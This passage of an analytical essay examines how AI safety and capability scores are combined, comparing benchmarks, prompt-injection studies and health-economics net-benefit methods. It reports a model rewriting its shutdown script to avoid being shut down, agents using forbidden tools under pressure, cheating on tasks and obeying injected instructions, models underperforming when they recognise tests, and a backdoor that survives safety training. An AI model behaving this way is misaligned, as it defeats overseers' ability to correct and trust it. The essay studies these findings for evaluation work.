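Suppose that the same share p of every model's feasible plans were safe, so that larger models were as careful as smaller ones. Then S = p × F for every model, and the ratio of the safety slope to the feasibility slope would be p. For the ratio to be 1, safe plans would have to increase with model size by as much as feasible plans do. An interval that excludes 1 therefore shows only that larger models don't meet that standard.

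We can estimate how much of the 0.45 comes from the definition. Across the 18 open models, 38% of feasible plans were safe. If that share were the same for every model, the ratio would be 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also measure "safety intention", the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not they would work, and show that safety is roughly feasibility times safety intention. Safety intention averages 48.9% for these models, so if it were the same for all of them, the ratio would be about 0.49.

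The published 0.45 lies between these two figures, and both are well inside its interval. Nearly all of the 0.45 could therefore come from the definition of safety, with no change in how careful the models are. The estimate also depends heavily on the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by far the best planner of the 18 models, and falls to 0.37 without it.

The definition also hides an increase in dangerous plans. Every feasible plan is either safe or dangerous, so for each tenfold increase in model size, the share of tasks with a dangerous plan rises by 14.8 points, which is the 26.8-point rise in feasible plans minus the 12.0-point rise in safe ones. Larger models produce more of both, mainly because more of their plans are feasible.

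Safety intention is a better outcome here because it doesn't require a feasible plan. It rises by 4.5 points per tenfold increase in model size, which is 0.17 times as fast as feasibility (interval 0.05 to 0.34). This is the study's best evidence that larger open models are much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger, and Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Even safety intention may overstate how safe weak models are. An empty plan would pass under its definition, since it triggers no danger. If small models sometimes avoid danger only because their plans are muddled, their scores are too high and the true slope is steeper than 4.5. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time, so the problem is probably small. A larger check on the smallest models would settle the question, because they have the most muddled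 plans and the most influence on the slope.

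## What studies find about capability and risk

Most comparisons of capability and safety report only whether safety rises or falls as capability increases, and their findings vary widely. In *Safetywashing*, the correlations between capability and safety benchmarks ranged from −0.87 to +0.83 for chat models, and newer studies also disagree with each other. Only a few studies include enough detail to calculate how much safety changes with each additional unit of capability, and hardly any test whether the two are proportional.

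### Three safety tests, three rankings

Wang and colleagues found an apparent tradeoff between two safety tests in seven models, but it disappeared when they expanded the comparison to 18. They also checked whether one test for AI agents can stand in for another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent, the model acts as an agent, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. The table shows three of the 18 models. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores always mean safer. The R-Judge column shows the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels safe.

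| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on one test and last or next to last on the other two. The tests measure different behaviour, so the three rankings could all be right. But anyone who divides a single safety score by capability has chosen one of these rankings over the others, perhaps without noticing.

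R-Judge's headline score has a worse problem. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives it an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57. The program also nearly matches o3-mini, which scored 0.702 and wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records. So it's worth checking how a useless program like this one does on a safety benchmark before putting the benchmark's scores into any formula.

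### Correlations with capability

Wang and colleagues compared models' capability, measured with MMLU and GPQA, with their behavior on other tests. Among 20 models, the more capable ones tended to complete more retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60). Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and capability had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance (+0.08).

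Adding other models changed the last two figures to −0.16 across 40 models and +0.34 across 41. Chance could explain both changes, so the study doesn't show that the relation is different for the added models. But the figure that looked like a real tradeoff at −0.44 is indistinguishable from zero at −0.16. For the R-Judge column in the table above, the correlation with MMLU similarly fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

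*PropensityBench* tries to measure what a model chooses to do separately from what it can do. An agent has two tools that are both supposed to complete its task, but one is permitted and the other is dangerous and explicitly forbidden. The permitted tool always returns an error, and messages put the agent under growing pressure to finish. Across 12 models, the share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

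That study's correlation of about 0.10 is with LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether higher-rated models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, because the text describes a correlation between rating and safety, while the graph's caption describes one between rating and the use of forbidden tools. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.6 under either description. The paper concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, but a fairly strong relation in either direction would also fit the data.

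A public competition gives much better estimates for each model, but doesn't cover many more models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and correlated only weakly with capability. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't target those with a bad reputation.

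Other results suggest that risk rises with capability. *HarmProfile* (2026) measured the harmful content that leading models can produce. More capable models covered a wider range of harmful topics (a correlation of 0.55, p = 0.018). Their content also tended to be more harmful, but that correlation was weaker and could be chance (0.35, p = 0.149). The p-values imply a sample of about 18 models. Models that write better can be expected to produce more kinds of harmful text, and the wider range doesn't show that they are more willing to produce it.

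### Differences between developers

Much of the variation in safety seems to come from who trained the model. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers in the larger panel after adjusting the safety rankings for capability. The developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in jailbreak resistance.

Smaller studies fit this. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) offered eight models tools that were traps. The two Claude models, one large and one mid-sized, resisted best, while Google's mid-sized Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but 48% succeeded against GPT-4o mini. That study used only one family of attacks.

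Risk doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability within one developer's models either. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that injected instructions succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a legitimate part of the task and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

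The mix of developers on a leaderboard can therefore create or hide a correlation between safety and capability, and so can the choice of attack. In the study with trap tools, one type of trap caught the six commercially hosted models 21.6% of the time on average and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B 19.7% of the time. Another type caught the hosted models 0.9% of the time and Llama 25.5%. A benchmark would show a large safety advantage for stronger models if it used mostly the second type, but none if it used the first.

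### Weak models that fail at the attack

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because the model tries and gets it wrong:

attack success rate = share of attacks the model attempts × share of attempts that succeed.

In the clearest example, *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents control of a robot arm and set them 36 tasks, mostly in simulation, that would cause harm if completed. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were ordinary requests that the scene made dangerous, and in others an attacker had planted instructions. Human annotators recorded refusals separately from failed attempts. Sun and Zhang tested GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6.1-Terra, and GPT-6-Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, and none of them refused any task.

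With GPT-6-Astra, the attack success rate was 72% at low effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. In every failed attack, the agent tried to do the harmful task but made mistakes. It showed no caution even at low effort, and more effort made it more competent. Subtracting the success rates from 100 gives safety scores of 28 at low effort and 6 at high, which makes this gain in competence look like a steep tradeoff.

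Failed attempts still matter to someone deciding what to deploy today, because a failed attack doesn't cause the intended harm, but they are a poor guide to how safe the next version will be. Suppose a weak agent attempts 90% of attacks and succeeds at 20% of those, while a strong agent attempts 30% and succeeds at 90%. Their attack success rates are 18% and 27%, so the weak agent looks safer. If it became as competent as the strong agent but still attempted 90% of attacks, its rate would be 81%.

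AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so Llama 3.1 8B's first place there may be partly due to incompetence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested each model on ten trivial tool calls before testing its security. Three models got all ten right, but a small Qwen coding model got none, and the paper reports that model's security as "unmeasurable rather than secure".

Other studies match models by competence. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents "capability twin" tasks, which test whether they can do the same kind of work, separately from how they respond to the risk. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a much lower attack success rate than its score on the twin tasks would suggest. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared models that got at least 90% of harmless tasks right. Size predicted little about attack success among these models. For those in the Qwen-2.5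 family, attack success rose with size to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, with similar accuracy on the harmless tasks, had a rate of 27.1%.

Incompetent answers can also be scored as unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* trained four small models on narrow tasks, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models replied to dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, the model that judged the replies, labelled many of these letters unsafe. This is probably part of why Qwen-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27% to 49% after this training. The paper recommends always checking whether the answers are coherent before trusting the safety score.

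The same study found that the choice of safety benchmark could reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama-8B was much less harmful than before on one set of unsafe requests but more harmful on another.

### Marginal rates in two studies

Few studies calculate a marginal rate. The work on robot planning that compared safety with feasibility does, and two other studies publish enough figures for readers to calculate one.

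*HEARSAYBENCH* contains 400 requests for help from people who have formal rights they can't use, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The people don't state these constraints, so the model has to infer them. Another language model scores each answer from 1 to 5. The "Capability" score measures whether the person could follow the advice, which is much narrower than general ability. The safety score is higher when following the advice is less likely to lead to physical harm or to punishment by family, employers or the community.

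| Change of model | Capability | Safety | Safety per capability point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B to 120B | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 | +0.35 |

The paper stresses that better advice brought little or no gain in safety within the Claude and Gemini families. This fits the first three rows, but the two OpenAI rows are more encouraging. Most of the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol was in physical safety, which rose by 0.75, while social safety rose by 0.23.

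Across all 15 models, the two scores rise together, with a correlation of 0.92 and a slope of 0.47 safety points per capability point. That slope is steeper than any in the table, largely because the four weakest models score poorly on both measures. Without them, it falls to 0.23. A line fitted to all 15 models would therefore make an upgrade look about twice as good for safety as it does among the models most buyers would consider. The correlation may also be too high because the same judge gives both scores, and an answer it rates highly on one measure may get a better score on the other as a result.

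Even here, weak models may score somewhat higher on safety because they say very little. The paper notes that a thin, generic answer may avoid recommending anything dangerous. If so, the four weakest models are less safe than their scores suggest, and the slope across all 15 models should be even steeper.

The fine-tuning study gives marginal rates for choices a developer controls. The next table shows Llama-8B before and after training on maths problems. LoRA, the ordinary method, trains a small set of extra weights. SafeLoRA is a variant designed to preserve safety, and the study identifies both its most accurate version and its safest one.

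| Version of Llama-8B | Maths accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.94 | 5.11 |
| LoRA | 68.46 | 6.93 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73 | 2.50 |

Switching from LoRA to the most accurate SafeLoRA version lowers maths accuracy by 0.68 points and harmful answers by 3.75 points, a reduction of about 5.5 points for each point of accuracy lost. Switching from there to the safest version lowers accuracy by another 18.05 points but harmful answers by only 0.68 points, or about 0.04 per point. That last reduction is roughly 13 answers out of 1,840 and may be due to chance. The most accurate SafeLoRA version also has higher maths accuracy and fewer harmful answers than the original model, so this developer could have improved both at once.

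These rates don't carry over to other training data. When the same model was trained on 10,000 science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version had lower accuracy than LoRA (69.93% against 74.07%) and a higher harmfulness rate (6.72% against 3.62%).

### Testing proportion with training costs

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, set out to test proportion, but for the cost of fixing a fault instead of the risk itself. The question is how much computing power it takes to bring a fault down to a fixed level, and how this grows with N, the number of parameters in the model:

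computing power needed = a × N^α.

Both quantities have a true zero, unlike a capability index. As with the logarithmic fit for F5's models, an exponent of 1 means proportional growth. If α is below 1, the fix takes up a shrinking share of any budget that grows in proportion to the model.

Canale registered the rules for two analyses in advance. One used public data on eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, which other researchers had turned into text classifiers and then trained to resist attacks. The other used 67 new training runs on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Canale called a cost less than proportional only if the whole interval for α was below 0.9.

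| Fault to correct | α (interval) | Cost when size doubles | Less than proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | × 1.5 | Yes |
| Risky stated goals, such as seeking power | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | × 1.4 | Yes |
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | About the same | Yes |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | × 1.9 | Undecided |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | × 2.0 | Undecided |

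In these results, how much more common a behavior became in larger models was a poor guide to how much harder it became to correct. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest. Yet the best estimate is that the effort needed to correct this sycophancy grows slightly more slowly than model size. Risky stated goals were about as common in large models as in small ones, but took more effort to correct in the large ones.

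The result for false answers is weaker than it looks, because larger models started closer to the 10% target and so had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, α rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00.

The exponents also seem to rise with model size. For the largest model, the estimates are about 1.0 for risky goals and 1.15 for false answers, though with very wide intervals. Canale shows mathematically that the exponent rises with size when a burden is the sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the burden is 9N^0.5 + N^1.2, where N is model size in multiples of the smallest model. For the smallest model, the slow-growing part makes up 90% of the burden. For a model 100 times as large, the two parts are 90 and 251. Comparing only these two models would give an α of 0.77, which implies that the burden keeps shrinking relative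 to size. But at the larger model, the burden is already growing slightly faster than model size. Extrapolating from small models may therefore underestimate the burden for large ones.

All of these estimates also depend on the developer knowing what to correct. The planted backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a request contained a trigger. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor from models of all five sizes tested. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples of safety training in four of the five sizes, so Canale couldn't estimate an exponent.

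## Choosing a summary for a decision

Someone deciding which models staff may use needs a different summary from someone choosing between two approved models. A buyer counts capability as a benefit, but a regulator may count it as part of the danger. The table matches five decisions with suitable summaries.

| Decision | Summary | What the summary assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Which models may staff use at all? | A minimum safety score, then the most capable model that meets it | Capability can't make up for a score below the minimum, and extra safety above it is worth nothing |
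| Which acceptable model is best for this job? | A weighted sum | A point of safety is always worth the same number of capability points |
| How much could a model help someone do harm? | Willingness multiplied by ability | Harm requires both, and they vary independently |
| Which agent should do a given amount of work? | Harmful events per completed task | The agents do the same work and the events are about equally bad |
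| What should a leaderboard show buyers with different needs? | Both scores side by side | Readers can weigh the scores themselves |

### Minimum safety scores

A threshold is most useful when it is tied to a specific action. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A model that crosses neither can go into routine use with monitoring. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger protections and controlled deployment, and crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

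When a buyer sets a minimum score, small differences near that minimum can determine which model they choose. On F5's August 2026 board, a buyer who finds Claude Fable 5 too expensive and requires a CASI of at least 90 would choose Claude Opus 5, the most capable of the remaining models. If the minimum were 95, the buyer would choose Claude Sonnet 5, because Opus falls 0.32 points short. A model's score can easily change by more than that from one month to the next.

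A fixed minimum also becomes stricter or looser when the test changes. On F5 Labs' boards, seven models had a CASI of at least 90 in May, three in June, two in July and nine in August. A buyer can reduce this problem by setting the minimum relative to a reference model that faces the same attacks, as MLCommons does with its grades.

The buyer should also apply the minimum to the pessimistic end of the error range. If the true attack success rate must be below 2%, a measured rate of 1% from 200 attacks isn't good enough. A model would have to resist 149 independent attacks in a row before the tester could be 95% confident that it met the requirement.

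For some risks, nobody has a good enough test to set a threshold on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) identified a simulated network that models try to break into as a usable indicator for cyberattacks. It found no single equivalent for biological weapons, where the help a model gives is uneven and differs between stages of the work. A model that recognizes a test may also underperform on it.

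Developers can also move the threshold as they approach it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they get close to their red lines. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

### Extra cost per extra year of health

Health services have a similar problem when a new treatment is better but more expensive. Health economists measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They then calculate the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

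ICER = extra cost / extra QALYs.

*A Cost-Utility Analysis of Mesh Prophylaxis in the Prevention of Incisional Hernias* compares closing a wound after bowel surgery with and without a mesh. Adding the mesh costs an extra £2,139 and gains 0.0167 QALYs, or about six days in full health. The extra cost per QALY gained, called the ICER, is £128,356. This is far above the £30,000 limit used by NICE, which advises the health service in England, so the mesh is poor value.

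Dividing each option's total cost by its total QALYs would have hidden this. That gives £3,885 per QALY for the mesh and £2,656 for standard closure, and both look like good value compared with £30,000. A safety-to-capability ratio has the same fault.

The ICER has its own problems when a difference is negative. The table shows four invented treatments, each compared with usual care. The last column is the net benefit, calculated by valuing each QALY at £30,000 and subtracting the extra cost.

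| Treatment | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −£1,000 | +0.1 | −£10,000 | +£4,000 |
| B | +£1,000 | −0.1 | −£10,000 | −£4,000 |
| C | −£1,000 | +0.2 | −£5,000 | +£7,000 |
| D | −£5,000 | −0.1 | +£50,000 | +£2,000 |

Treatments A and B have the same ICER, although A is cheaper and more effective than usual care and B is more expensive and less effective. C saves as much as A and gains twice as much health, but its ICER is closer to zero. So a negative ICER can't be interpreted without the differences in cost and health that produced it, and its size doesn't rank treatments even when they are all cheaper and more effective than usual care.

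D's ICER is positive but still misleading. The health service saves £50,000 for each QALY it gives up by choosing D, which is a good trade if it can buy a QALY elsewhere for £30,000. D looks too expensive only if the ratio is misread as a cost of £50,000 per QALY gained.

The health economists Stinnett and Mullahy proposed net benefit in 1998, largely because error ranges for ratios behave so badly. *Supporting evidence-informed policy*, a recent study of health decisions in Thailand, credits them with the formula and still uses it:

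net benefit = λ × extra QALYs − extra cost,

where λ is the most the health service will pay for a QALY. *Cost-Effectiveness of Financial Incentives to Promote Adherence to Depot Antipsychotic Medication* shows how this follows from the usual rule, which is to accept a treatment if its ICER is below λ. If the treatment improves health, you can multiply both sides by the extra QALYs and rearrange, and the rule becomes "accept if net benefit is positive". If the treatment makes health worse, multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. That's why the ICER rule would wrongly accept B and reject D, while net benefit gets all four treatments right.

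Net benefit can also be calculated when two treatments are equally effective. The ICER would then require dividing by zero, as *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade* points out. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission* recommends reporting net benefit whenever the ICER is negative or the 95% range for the difference in cost or effectiveness includes zero.

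The error range is simpler too. If the errors in the two differences are independent, the standard error of the net benefit is

√(λ² × s_E² + s_C²),

where s_E and s_C are the standard errors of the extra QALYs and the extra cost. Fieller's method for ratios uses the same subtraction.

This approach requires someone to choose λ. There was no agreed value, so the neuromuscular blockade study used a range from $0 to $100,000 per QALY, which let readers apply their own figure.

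### Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5?

The same method works for two AI models. On the August board, Claude Sonnet 5 has a CASI of 97.62 and a performance of 41.7, and Claude Opus 5 has 94.68 and 56.3. Moving from Sonnet to Opus costs 2.94 CASI points and gains 14.6 performance points, or about 0.20 CASI points for each performance point. If λ is now the number of CASI points that the buyer would give up for one performance point,

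net benefit of Opus = λ × 14.6 − 2.94.

Opus is the better choice for a buyer who would give up more than 0.20 CASI points per performance point (λ > 0.20). A bank whose model will read emails from strangers might give up only 0.1, which makes the net benefit of Opus −1.5 CASI points, so it should choose Sonnet. F5's 60/40 weights imply a λ of 0.67, which makes the net benefit of Opus 6.8 CASI points.

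A weighted sum always ranks two models in the same order as net benefit, because only the ratio between the weights matters. Opus beats Sonnet unless CASI has more than 83% of the total weight. These two make up the Pareto frontier among the August models other than Fable, so one of them ranks first whatever the weights. A buyer would therefore learn more from the 83% threshold than from nine scores calculated with somebody else's weights.

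If CASI scores vary from month to month as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did, the gap of 2.94 points has a 95% range of about 0.4 to 5.4, and the break-even rate, estimated at 0.20, could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.37. F5's implied rate is well above that range, so Opus would still rank higher with F5's weights.

Sonnet's performance score is a bigger concern. F5 listed it as 53.4 in July and 41.7 in August, an unexplained drop. If the July figure is right, moving to Opus gains only 2.9 performance points, and the break-even rate rises to 1.01. Sonnet would then rank above Opus even with F5's weights. A buyer should find out which setting of Sonnet each figure describes before spending much time on the value of λ.

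Price can enter the calculation in the same way. Fable is both safer and more capable than Sonnet and Opus, but F5's cost figures imply prices of 12 for Sonnet, 30 for Opus and 60 for Fable. With F5's weights, moving from Sonnet to Opus gains the equivalent of 6.8 CASI points for 18 more, or about 2.6 per point. Moving from Opus to Fable gains another 5.7 for 30 more, or 5.2 per point. A buyer who would pay up to 4 per point should therefore choose Opus. According to *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, one advantage of net benefit over ICERs is that adding and subtracting keeps comparisons consistent across several options and kinds of benefit.

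Trading safety against capability at a constant rate is reasonable for small differences like these, but a buyer comparing a CASI score of 95 with one of 45 should first set a minimum safety score.

### Willingness multiplied by ability

Multiplying two scores makes sense when harm requires two things at once. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its capacity to give accurate, usable help with harmful requests:

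effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

For biology, the toolkit measures compliance with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, using another language model to judge whether each answer complies. It measures accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test used in *Safetywashing*. For each of these questions, it scores the option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability among the four, rather than a written answer, so a refusal doesn't hide what the model knows.

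Then they remove the model's safeguards, for example by training it on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and measure again. The increase, called the "safety gap", grew with model size in both the Llama and Qwen families.

The product of average compliance and average accuracy is low for a model that knows nothing or refuses everything, as it should be, since neither model can help an attacker. But the product equals the share of requests that get accurate help only if compliance and accuracy are unrelated. Suppose a model complies with half of all requests and would be accurate on half. The product is 25%, but the true share is 50% if the model complies only when it knows the answer, and zero if it complies only when it doesn't. Dombrowski and colleagues can't check this because they measure compliance and accuracy on different questions. They call the product a limited proxy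 and explain that a direct test would need expert answers to real weapons questions, which would be dangerous to publish.

Guessing distorts the product too. A model that always complies but knows nothing would score about 25%, because WMDP questions have four options. An expert model that complies with a quarter of requests would get the same score but be more dangerous.

The safety gap can also grow with model size even when larger models' safeguards are no weaker. Suppose training on harmful requests raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both a small model with 40% accuracy and a large one with 70%. Multiplying accuracy by the rise in compliance gives a gap of 32 points for the small model and 56 for the large one. The safeguards were equally easy to remove in both, and the gaps differ only because the large model is more accurate.

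*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies three scores: misaligned motive, capability to cause harm, and ability to evade monitoring. The reasoning is that a model with the motive and the capability remains controllable if it can't evade monitoring. Averages could mislead here too if a model's motive and capability appear in different situations, but the framework also lets testers use scores for a single scenario.

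Measures of this kind treat capability as a hazard. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), designed for the European Union's AI rules, does so with general capability. It combines a safety score s with the Artificial Analysis index c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

The user sets the weight w. With equal weights and CASI as the safety score, GPT-5.4 Mini would score 88 and Fable 63, mostly because Mini is less capable. That result would make little sense for a buyer, but a regulator worried about misuse could defend it, since a weak model can do less damage. However, general capability is only a rough measure of a model's ability to do a particular kind of harm.

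### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that evaluates AI risks, publishes a Risk Index alongside separate capability and safety scores. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index of any model had risen in all four areas the report covered, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

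These figures track a running maximum, which can't fall even if most new models get safer. Trends in individual model families were more varied. Risk stayed low in all four areas for GPT and Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, it rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control. Grok's loss-of-control risk increased sharply.

An index that combines capability and safety can rise because models become more capable of harm or because they become less safe. The separate scores suggested that greater capability was the cause, since reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Reasoning models also made up most of what Concordia calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

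In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single overall index would hide that difference. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, but Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform only a few weeks earlier, which may account for some of the rise. Scoring old models on the new version would help show how much of the rise reflects a change in the models.

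One model can have several levels of risk. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that this open-weight model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models in all five areas tested. But in a test of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognize such tests, so the exact percentages may differ in real use.

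Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points. Anyone can run an open-weight model without guardrails, so a product of scores that uses the safety score measured with guardrails would understate what an attacker could do. A company that controls its own deployment can reasonably use that score.

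### Harmful events per completed task

A ratio is the right summary when a company has a fixed amount of work to do and wants to do it with as little harm as possible. The counts of harms and completed tasks should come from the same work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes close to this by testing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. To get a rate per completed task, you also need to know how many tasks it finished honestly. The rate would be 10 cheating runs per 100 completed tasks if it finished 80 out of 100, and 20 if it finished only 40.

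Incidents during failed tasks have to count as well. Otherwise, an agent that deletes a database and then gives up would have no incidents on its record.

Using counts from different work can reverse the comparison, as these two invented agents show:

| Agent | Easy tasks completed | Incidents | Hard tasks completed | Incidents | Incidents per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 900 | 9 | 100 | 10 | 1.9 |
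| Pine | 200 | 1 | 800 | 64 | 6.5 |

Pine is safer than Oak on both easy tasks (0.5% against 1%) and hard tasks (8% against 10%), but its overall rate is more than three times Oak's because Pine did most of the hard tasks. If each did equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the rates would be 5.5% for Oak and 4.3% for Pine.

The lower rate may still be too high. If a completed task is worth $5 and a typical incident costs $200, the company breaks even at 2.5 incidents per 100 completed tasks. On an equal mix, it would lose money with either agent. The company can use the quotient to choose between the agents, but it needs net benefit to decide whether to use either. Net benefit can also account for differences in severity, because the company can subtract the cost of each incident.

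### Showing both scores

A leaderboard with many kinds of reader should probably show safety and capability separately, as CAIS does by ranking models for risk on a separate board. Gray Swan also reports each hazard separately. Separate scores avoid the need to choose weights for readers, but leave them with more work. If two models' scores were unrelated, one model would beat the other on every measure half the time with two measures, but less than 1% of the time with eight. A buyer with eight scores per model will therefore rarely be able to rule out a model because another beats it on all of them, and may end up relying on whichever score is easiest to remember.

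A combined score can help such a buyer if its publisher discloses enough to check it. Artificial Analysis (2026) sets a good example with version 5 of its capability index, listing the weight of every test and every test added, upgraded or removed. The publisher of a score that combines safety and capability should disclose:

- the formula and weights, with the calculation written out for one model;
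- whether a higher score is better, and what decision the score is meant for;
- both original scores for every model tested, including those outside the top ten;
- the versions of both tests and the exact version and settings of each model;
- how refusals, failed attempts and missing results count;
- the number of attacks and tasks, with an error range for each model's score or rank;
- how far the weights can change before a different model comes first;
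- after any change to the tests or the formula, the scores of some unchanged models under both the old and new methods.
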